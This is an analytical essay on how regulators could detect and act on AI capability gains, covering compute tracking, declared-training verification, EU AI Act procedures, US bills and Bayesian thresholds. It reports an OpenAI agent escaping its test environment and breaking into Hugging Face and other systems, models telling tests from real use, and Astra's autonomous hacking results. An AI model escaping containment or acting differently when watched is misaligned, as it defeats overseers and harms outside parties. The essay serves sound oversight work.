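Some physical signs, such as electricity generation, are poor evidence even of computing power. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people often take this as a sign that it will win in AI. But Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that the country is short of advanced chips and memory. More power lets China run less efficient chips but doesn't replace the missing ones.

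A count of the chips inside a country's borders also leaves out those its companies rent abroad. Data centres elsewhere in Asia have long rented computing power to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. After the United States tightened its rules on such rentals, Z.ai reportedly delayed some releases. If that account is correct, the company had relied on chips abroad that a satellite survey of China would have missed.

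Computing power is also an unreliable guide to ability. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Analysts watching for the large run that a new base model requires would have seen nothing, yet the Japanese institute's score more than doubled. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that this kind of later training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026. Better methods can also reduce the computing a project needs. If a project needs a third of the usual amount for a given result, a ceiling based on ordinary methods will be three times too low.

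The ceiling does not apply if a state copies a model instead of training one. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 700 gigabytes. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in one server, have about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total. A military unit that downloaded GLM-5.3, or stole a stronger model of similar size, could run it in an ordinary office, where satellites could not detect it. The number of chips would still limit how many copies the unit could run at once.

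### Checking what a state declares

Inspectors could learn more if states agreed to declare their large computations. A state would list its AI chips and their locations, and keep a log of what each group of chips did. During a training run, it would save checkpoints at regular intervals and give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each one, so that nobody could swap the files later undetected. The inspectors would then pick a stretch of training at random, start from the checkpoint at its beginning, and repeat the declared work on machines that both sides trust. If the result matches the next checkpoint, allowing for small numerical differences, the log is accurate for that stretch.

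Inspectors don't have to repeat everything. If a fraction *f* of the stretches are false and they check *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 5% of the log's entries are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Random checks can't find computing that was never logged, so inspectors also have to compare the declared work with what the chips could have done, and look for chips at undeclared sites. Even a truthful log doesn't show what the model can do. To find that out, the state would have to let inspectors test the final checkpoint, perhaps on sealed machines that release only the scores.

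Arms control offers a partial model. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, gave each one a unique identifier, and allowed each other up to 18 inspections a year. AI chips can have identifiers too, but their purpose is less obvious than a missile's. The same chip can plan deliveries and train a hacking model on the same day, so inspectors have to check how chips are used as well as where they are. Trained models are also harder to track than missiles because they can be copied over the internet.

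In a 2025 study of AI verification, Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that had tampered with its chips would still have to evade the monitoring devices and keep its own engineers quiet. But engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them properly against attack, so no state could rely on the full system today.

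### Adding up the signs

Without an agreement, a monitoring body has to combine weaker signs. Suppose it suspects that one of a country's industrial sites hides a training project. The site has a new high-voltage line and a large order of cooling equipment, and a local firm is advertising for chip engineers. Suppose also that each of these would turn up at one in five ordinary sites. If they are independent, all three would appear together at

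0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or one ordinary site in 125. Among 1,000 ordinary sites, about eight would look just as suspicious, so the signs justify a closer look but not a finding.

The signs are weaker evidence if they share a cause. A new factory may need both the power line and the cooling equipment, so a site with one will usually have the other. If they always come together, they count as one sign, and about 40 of the 1,000 ordinary sites would match. Likewise, three analysts who all assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip can all make the same error, however carefully each measures the cooling equipment.

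News reports often repeat the same measurement. The Straits Times, 日本時事新聞 and Anthropic all described CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware described Epoch AI's estimate of the gap. These four accounts cover only two measurements. An official can avoid double counting by tracing each claim to whoever ran the test or saw the document, and counting it once however many outlets carried it.

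Separate tests can share a weakness. Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute each ran GLM-5.3 themselves, so a faulty set-up in one laboratory would not have affected the others. But all three used the same 41 flaws in V8. If GLM-5.3 had memorised published attacks on those flaws, all three scores would be too high, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

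## How much evidence does the law require before a body may act?

A monitoring body that has several independent signs of a capability gain also needs legal authority to act on them. The EU's AI Act requires little evidence at the start of a case and more as the Commission moves towards ordering safeguards. In the United States, the laws in force mainly require companies to disclose evidence, and Congress is still debating how much evidence the government should need before it can stop a model.

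### From a suspicion to a recall

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the EU's scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model "with systemic risk", the category with the strictest duties under the Act. The alert has to describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company, but it doesn't have to include a test result.

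AISI's results on the Zero Energy range would probably support an alert about GPT-6.2 Astra, since they record 12 break-ins under known conditions. The panel would also have to show that the risk is concrete by explaining which European networks resemble the simulated one and who might attack them, because a general worry that models are getting better at hacking would not be enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of the 60, to vote for an alert. The panel can collect evidence before it votes. If three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing with companies and other interested parties. If a third of the members agree, the rapporteur, who is the expert in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible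 without the documents and that the request is no broader than necessary. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may read the documents, so most of the members who vote on an alert may have to rely on three colleagues' account of the evidence.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to open measures or close the alert. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel has answered. If the Office asks on day 13 and the panel answers a week later, the decision may not be due until day 34. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Office can ask.

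If the Office goes ahead, it will usually start with a request for information, which requires no proof that anything is wrong. The Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose, what it wants and by when. It can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, as Mondaq explains, so the answers should be more reliable than the voluntary assurances that METR asks developers for. Each later step draws on what the earlier ones produced:

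| Step | Evidence needed | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Reason to suspect a concrete risk, or a model with systemic risk | A decision on whether to open measures |
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated purpose and legal basis | Test records, training details and other documents |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers from the company, or a systemic risk to investigate | The Office's own test results, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code |
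| Request for safeguards (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk | Changes to the model or to how the company offers it |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Grounds for thinking the measure necessary and appropriate | The model's partial or complete removal from the EU market |

Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests safeguards, but not before it requests a recall, even though a recall is more severe. The Commission would still be unwise to seek a recall on weaker evidence. The company has the right to be heard and can challenge the measure in court, where EU law requires it to be proportionate. The court would probably overturn such a recall.

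The Commission can request information on its own initiative, without waiting for an alert. In August 2026 it sent a request to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. An insider's report could also start a case, but the engineer whose company's model broke into a simulated network would need to choose the right channel. The AI Office's general complaints tool requires complainants to identify themselves and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The whistleblower tool covers those providers, and the engineer could use it to answer the Office's follow-up questions anonymously.

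The Commission appointed the panel too late for one of its intended uses. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its full powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, when ten of those twelve months had passed (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). No alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the panel has not sent one, because the regulation doesn't require the panel's secretariat to publish alerts. The Office could also receive an alert and close it without announcing either.

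### Counting operations instead of testing ability

The second ground for an alert depends on "high-impact capabilities", the Act's term for abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. To measure these directly, officials would need suitable tests, good elicitation and comparable results for other companies' models. As a shortcut, Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

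Analysts often estimate this number from the size of the model and its training data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trained on. (For a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, *N* counts only those.) A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the line. With 17 trillion tokens it needs 1.02 × 10^25 and is over it. The extra 2 trillion tokens would change the model's legal status, but would probably make little difference to what it can do.

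The presumption is useful mainly because it applies before anyone has tested the model. A company can predict the total training compute from its plans and notify the Commission before the model is finished. The total also doesn't depend on the testers' skill, and a model can't lower it by failing a test on purpose. Officials who doubt the figure can check it against chip records and invoices.

The computing threshold also errs in both directions. It includes models that used a lot of computing but learned little from it, and more of these cross it as computing gets cheaper. A run of 10^25 operations might cost about $14 million, which is a small project for a leading developer. But the threshold misses capable models from developers with better methods. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model that took 10^25 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^24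 in two years, far below the threshold. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers, gaining abilities that would have cost much more to develop from scratch.

The Act has a remedy for each error, and the threshold mainly determines who has to produce evidence first. If a model is above the threshold, the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it has to substantiate the argument. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for including it, using criteria such as benchmark results, the model's size and its number of users. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert.

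American legislators use a higher threshold, 10^26 operations, for the models they call "frontier". The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A company that trained a modest base model and then used a lot of computing to improve it would be more likely to cross the threshold. The bill would require officials to take gains in efficiency into account, but it would only let them raise the threshold. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

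### What American companies have to report

State laws currently impose most of the evidence requirements in the United States. Tam's *United States* describes the main ones. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give them 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

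These deadlines apply to incidents, not to capability gains. If a company's new model suddenly became much better at hacking, SB 53 would not require a report within 15 days. The gain might appear in the transparency report the company has to publish when it releases the model. If the company did not release the model, the gain might appear in the summaries of risk assessments that large developers send the state, normally every three months. A monitoring body that relied on these documents could learn of a gain months late, and only in the developer's own words. The Illinois audits will help check whether a company followed its framework, but an auditor could confirm that the company ran every promised test without establishing that the tests were any good.

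A law's wording can determine whether a company must report an incident. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its closed environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report this incident only if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any loss of control of a frontier model.

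Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. A monitoring body would most want to hear about such a case, because it may be the first sign outside the company of what an unreleased model can do.

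The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, provides for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data and away from attackers. But if a company disputes its score, it can't show the test to outside experts, and an ally can't check the result before acting on it. The order also required the voluntary testing framework that the White House was still keeping private in September. Lau and colleagues reported that developers had seen a draft by late July.

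The administration has also restricted models without a purpose-built law or a published test. It placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and lifted them after a standoff with the company. The Institute for Law & AI sees a due-process problem when the government uses powers that Congress didn't design for AI, and wants legislation to fix it. A company can't easily show that it has met a standard it hasn't been told about.

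### What it would take to stop a model

Several federal proposals would set a standard of evidence for a body to meet before it may act, though none is law. They differ in how much officials would have to show, and to whom.

| Proposal | What somebody has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Department: an imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, with later review by a hearing and a court |
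| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department: a foreseeable and imminent risk of a specified kind | A federal court |
| MONITOR Act | Developer: that the model should receive approval for release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Developer: that the model meets government safety standards | The Commerce Department, whose secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

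The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model has to contribute by helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Help with a weapon counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. To show this, officials would need more than a high score on virology questions; they would need a comparison with what people can find without AI, like the laboratory trial in which one group had only the internet.

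A "material" risk has no numerical threshold. Two officials who both put the chance of a disaster at 2% could disagree about whether that risk was material, and more testing wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce act before proving the case. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a preliminary determination would be enough for a provisional order, which could stop even a company's internal use of a model. This order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

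These deadlines suit some kinds of evidence better than others. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, so a laboratory with a suitable range could repeat such a test many times in 45 days. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is too long for a provisional order but would fit into the 135 days that a provisional and a final order would cover together. The laboratory trial with novices took even longer to produce results, so in biology the Secretary would probably have to decide whether to renew the order without a trial's results.

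The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to prove its case before it could act. The draft uses the same thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people, but the risk must also be imminent and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Even if Commerce officials had determined that a model posed an imminent risk, they would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

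Critics objected to how the court would weigh the evidence. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from an independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. It would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Evaluators would not need a licence, so companies could look for an undemanding evaluator. A judge might then have to choose between a weak evaluation and a government case that officials had put together in a few days.

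Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Cimino accepted that a power with too high a bar would never be used when needed, but thought that a power to halt models also required safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* points out that under workplace safety law a court can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side. That precedent supports Mowshowitz's view that action on AI should come first and argument later.

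Mowshowitz also complained that the thresholds were so high that an incident like the Hugging Face breach would not trigger anything. This seems too strong, because the draft would require a developer to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Officials could also use a breach that did little damage as evidence that the next one might do much more, since the power to block a model depends on the risk of a disaster. They would still have to persuade the court that the disaster was imminent.

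The newer bills move much of the work to developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December, as a full licensing system. If the evidence is inconclusive, the regulator could keep the model off the market by withholding approval. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. This would strengthen the evidence more than the other bills would, because the evaluators would see models that the public never does. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost immediately.

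The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. This is the hardest standard to apply. Anthropic's estimates of its speedup before Mythos Preview varied so much that the company could have been on either side of a threefold limit. Officials would have to settle the index, the starting point and the permitted error before setting the limit, or every enforcement case would become a dispute over statistics.

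### Who should carry the burden of proof?

Suppose a model fails a simulated attack ten times out of ten. The government has no successful attack to cite as proof of danger, but ten failures are far too few for the developer to prove that the model would almost never succeed. Whether the government may act therefore depends on which side the law requires to prove its case, as it will in many real disputes.

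People who want the government to bear the burden of proof worry that it could abuse emergency powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers the FRONTIER Act stronger than Anthropic's draft. But he sees why someone who takes safety seriously might limit these powers, since a president who disliked an AI company could easily misuse them. Requiring the government to produce evidence in court would make such misuse harder. The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives the worry some basis, whatever the merits of the government's case.

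Another objection to making developers prove safety is that they may have no accepted way to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relies on evaluation methods and other tools that don't yet exist. If the law required a proof that nobody knew how to give, officials would have to either ban every advanced model or approve some on grounds they couldn't explain. Large companies could also afford far more testing than small ones, so a strict rule might protect them from competitors.

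One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they have the evidence. A company has its unreleased models, training records and transcripts of failed tests, and officials may not know that these exist. Requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to run tests, because missing tests count against it. If the government had to prove danger instead, a company that tested little would leave little evidence against itself. Drug companies already have to show regulators that a medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it.

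The most demanding version for AI is Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework, which would require developers to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Using government facilities would answer the objection that, under the medical model, a company can design tests it expects to pass. But a medicine has a stated use and dose, while people could still give a general-purpose model new tools and tasks after its approval.

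An interim order can also shift the burden of proof in practice. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the EU's enforcers to issue more corrective orders than large fines in their first year. Weijdema thinks the bigger danger for a business is having to stop using a system until someone can prove that it complies, Help Net Security reported. The company then loses money every day the question stays open, even if the authority would eventually have to justify its order in court.

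The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading whoever decides. Developers should have to produce the evidence, because they can supply test records and access to a model far more easily than officials can reconstruct them. The fear of abuse is mainly a reason to put the burden of persuasion on the government when it wants to shut a model down for long. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this division for the largest developers. It would give licensed evaluators access to those developers' unredacted records at any time, and would make the Secretary justify an emergency order at a hearing. If a developer refused to hand over the records of those ten failed runs, whoever decides the case at the hearing could treat the refusal as evidence against the developer.

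## When should a body act before a gain is confirmed?

If a monitoring body waits until it has confirmed a capability gain, the harm may already have happened. If it acts on a rumour, it may take a harmless model away from its users or set up an ineffective rule that is never repealed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The report makes no policy recommendations, but it helps explain why the dilemma is getting harder. Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test before release could miss a dangerous ability.

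### The argument over "evidence-based" policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt a "highly committal" policy. The case for this is fairly strong, because a ban or licensing law is hard to undo, and one based on a mistaken account of the risk burdens people without making them safer. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz adds that governments should first understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If criminals can already do the same damage with ordinary software, blocking a model mainly hurts its honest users. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past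 cases to check them against.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all of these authors in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also learn most about the harms that are easiest to measure, and a dangerous system can work well for a long time. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before exploding on the tenth. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the same calculation used for a model's unbroken run of successes or failures.

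The most pointed argument from Casper and colleagues is that industries facing regulation have often asked for more evidence in order to delay it. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. These ties justify reading the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The tobacco case shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that AI companies are doing so.

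Casper and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful to a monitoring body, between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their models, and process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by making them register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. A lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, which will produce some of that evidence. Without process rules, companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer might later use the documents in court.

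Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them, and the UK and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute. One objection is that the measures would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. That reply is weaker for small companies, which have made fewer promises and have fewer staff. Another objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

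The two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although they gave regulators no particular role in these. Requiring strong evidence for a ban is compatible with requiring little for a request for documents. Neither side settles how much evidence is enough for a given measure in the weeks before the tests are finished.

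### From a suspicion to a decision

A monitoring body can work out when to act if it is willing to estimate some probabilities and losses. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose the body thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's unreleased model has made a dangerous gain. An engineer then reports that the model has broken into a simulated network. The body judges that it would be twice as likely to hear such a report if the gain were real. This factor of two is called the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

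odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Doubling the odds gives 2 to 19, a chance of about 9.5% (2/21). The report is useful, but the gain is still probably not real.

Suppose the body has an independent test instead of the report. The test detects a real gain 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, so a positive result is 18 times as likely if the gain is real. A positive result therefore brings the odds to 18 to 19, raising the chance that the gain is real from 5% to about 49%. With both the report and a positive test, the chance would be about 65%, provided the two are independent.

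A negative result from this test would lower the chance from 5% to about 0.6%. Few tests of dangerous capabilities are that reliable. If the test detected half of real gains, a negative result would lower the chance only to 2.7%.

Next, the body needs to know how high the chance has to be before it acts. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly and *B* the net benefit of acting when the gain is real. If *p* is the chance that the gain is real, acting is better than doing nothing when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

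p > C/(B + C).

A needless request for documents might do 1 unit of harm, mostly by wasting staff time, while a justified one might be worth 50 because it allows the body to take stronger measures in time. The body should ask whenever the chance exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, so it could have asked before the engineer wrote. Needlessly blocking a release does far more harm. With a *C* of 40 and a *B* of 60, the body should block only if the chance exceeds 40%. The engineer's report doesn't bring the chance close to 40%, but the positive test does.

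The evidence a body needs therefore depends on the action it proposes. An official who asks whether the evidence is "good enough" can't get a sensible answer without naming that action.

The same numbers show when a test is worth paying for. With only the engineer's report, blocking the release immediately has an expected value of about −30, since it would probably be a mistake. If the body tests first and blocks only after a positive result, the expected value is

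(0.095 × 0.9 × 60) − (0.905 × 0.05 × 40) ≈ 3.3.

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the body should run the test if it costs less than 3.3 units. This assumes that nobody can misuse the model during the test. If the company is about to release the model, people could misuse it before the test ends, so the body should also count the expected harm from waiting.

### Where the formula misleads

The starting figure of 5% has a large effect on the answer, and the body may have little basis for it:

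| Chance before any evidence | After the engineer's report alone | After the positive test alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 18% | 67% |

After a positive test, a body would block the release only if its starting chance was above about 3.6%. A body that started at 1% would not block it, while one that started at 10% would block it with some confidence. Few people could say whether the true figure is above or below 3.6%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that risk estimates for rare or new kinds of catastrophe tend to rest on debatable assumptions and cover a very broad range. Expert opinion doesn't always help, as AISI's mistaken forecast for its Zero Energy range shows.

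This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, but a body can still check whether its decision would change anywhere within the plausible range. After the engineer's report, the request for documents passes its threshold in every row, though only just in the first, while blocking the release falls short of its threshold in every row. The body would need to argue about the starting figure only after a positive test.

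A body can also err by treating dependent reports as independent. If three engineers report the break-in independently, each report doubles the odds, and the chance rises from 5% to about 30%. If all three heard about it from the same colleague, the chance should stay close to 9.5%, the level after one report. A body that multiplied the ratios anyway could take a serious measure based on one colleague's account.

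The formula also adds up costs and benefits as if they all fell on the same person. Suppose blocking the release costs 40 whether or not the gain is real. A *B* of 60 then means the block prevents harm worth 100. If the company would bear the whole cost of the block but only a tenth of the harm, it would be paying 40 to avoid a loss of 10, so it would have no financial reason to hold the model back even if it were certain the gain was real. Officials can have the opposite bias, since they don't lose the sales and the public may blame them for a disaster. The people who estimate the costs should therefore not all work for the company or all for the body.

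The rule becomes even less reliable when the possible harm is very large. If someone sets *B* at 10,000, the threshold for blocking a release falls to 0.4%, and almost any rumour would meet it. Supporters of a high bar are right to worry that anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster can justify almost anything. Considering marginal risk, which Casado wants governments to study, would partly limit *B*. If another company already sells an equally capable model, a block prevents much less harm. If that cut *B* from 60 to 10, the body would need to be 80% sure before blocking the release.

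Finally, the formula compares each measure only with doing nothing. At 49%, blocking the release has an expected value of about 9. If the company could instead release the model only to vetted users, with a *C* of 10 and a *B* of 50, the expected value would be about 19. The milder measure would then be better, even though the evidence is strong enough for the block.

EU law already requires this comparison. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the EU AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity, explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work equally well. They apply this to the tests a regulator may demand. To assess the risk that a criminal uses a model to attack open-source software, a regulator might start with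 HonestCyberEval, a cheap test in which the model is told which pieces of code contain planted flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. Passing is only weak evidence that it could succeed, so the regulator would then move on to a more realistic and expensive test, such as BountyBench or CyberGym.

Mougan and colleagues argue that this gradual approach also fits the precautionary principle, which binds EU authorities, because evaluators keep testing until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. A leading model would probably pass the low-effort test immediately, so the approach saves the most work on weaker models.

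### When a company "cannot rule out" a gain

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach this level. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High", the level below.

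OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption and protection of the model's weights. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began using automated monitors to check the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including during training. These monitors could alert staff to interrupt the model. OpenAI promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test Astra. It separately paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Astra.

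The August statement contained no test scores, so outsiders could not check it. That was acceptable for the measures OpenAI took, because OpenAI was restricting only its own work and could relax the measures later. For a government considering a ban, the statement was only a strong lead.

"Cannot rule out" can mean very little by itself, because a company can't rule anything out if it has run no tests or if all its tests are saturated. The phrase is informative if the company had previously ruled the capability out for similar models and can say which new result changed its assessment. OpenAI met the first condition in August but not the second.

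Other companies had made similar decisions about biology. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, but acted because it could no longer rule that out. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models that year after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Nobody has established whether those safeguards were necessary, and the laboratory trial with novices that summer was too imprecise to settle the question.

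OpenAI got an answer sooner, 25 days after its first statement. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that it had learned about the older flaws used in the test during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. On that version, Astra ran code of its choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it used two flaws that nobody had previously reported.

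The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in OpenAI's laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that security experts supervised the model but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user account and gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

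Outside tests were more mixed. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one challenge, Astra found a flaw in a widely used database that let it run commands on the server. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its tests therefore confirmed a large gain over the earlier model, but not that Astra had crossed OpenAI's threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or what makes one "hardened". OpenAI may also have got more out of the model than Irregular did, since it gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested without access to the public internet.

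AISI's December results on its Zero Energy range relate more closely to the second part of the definition, because the models had only a broad goal and no planted route to follow. The institute thought the results supported the Critical rating, according to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (cursdeguvernare.ro). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre was more cautious, saying the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reported.

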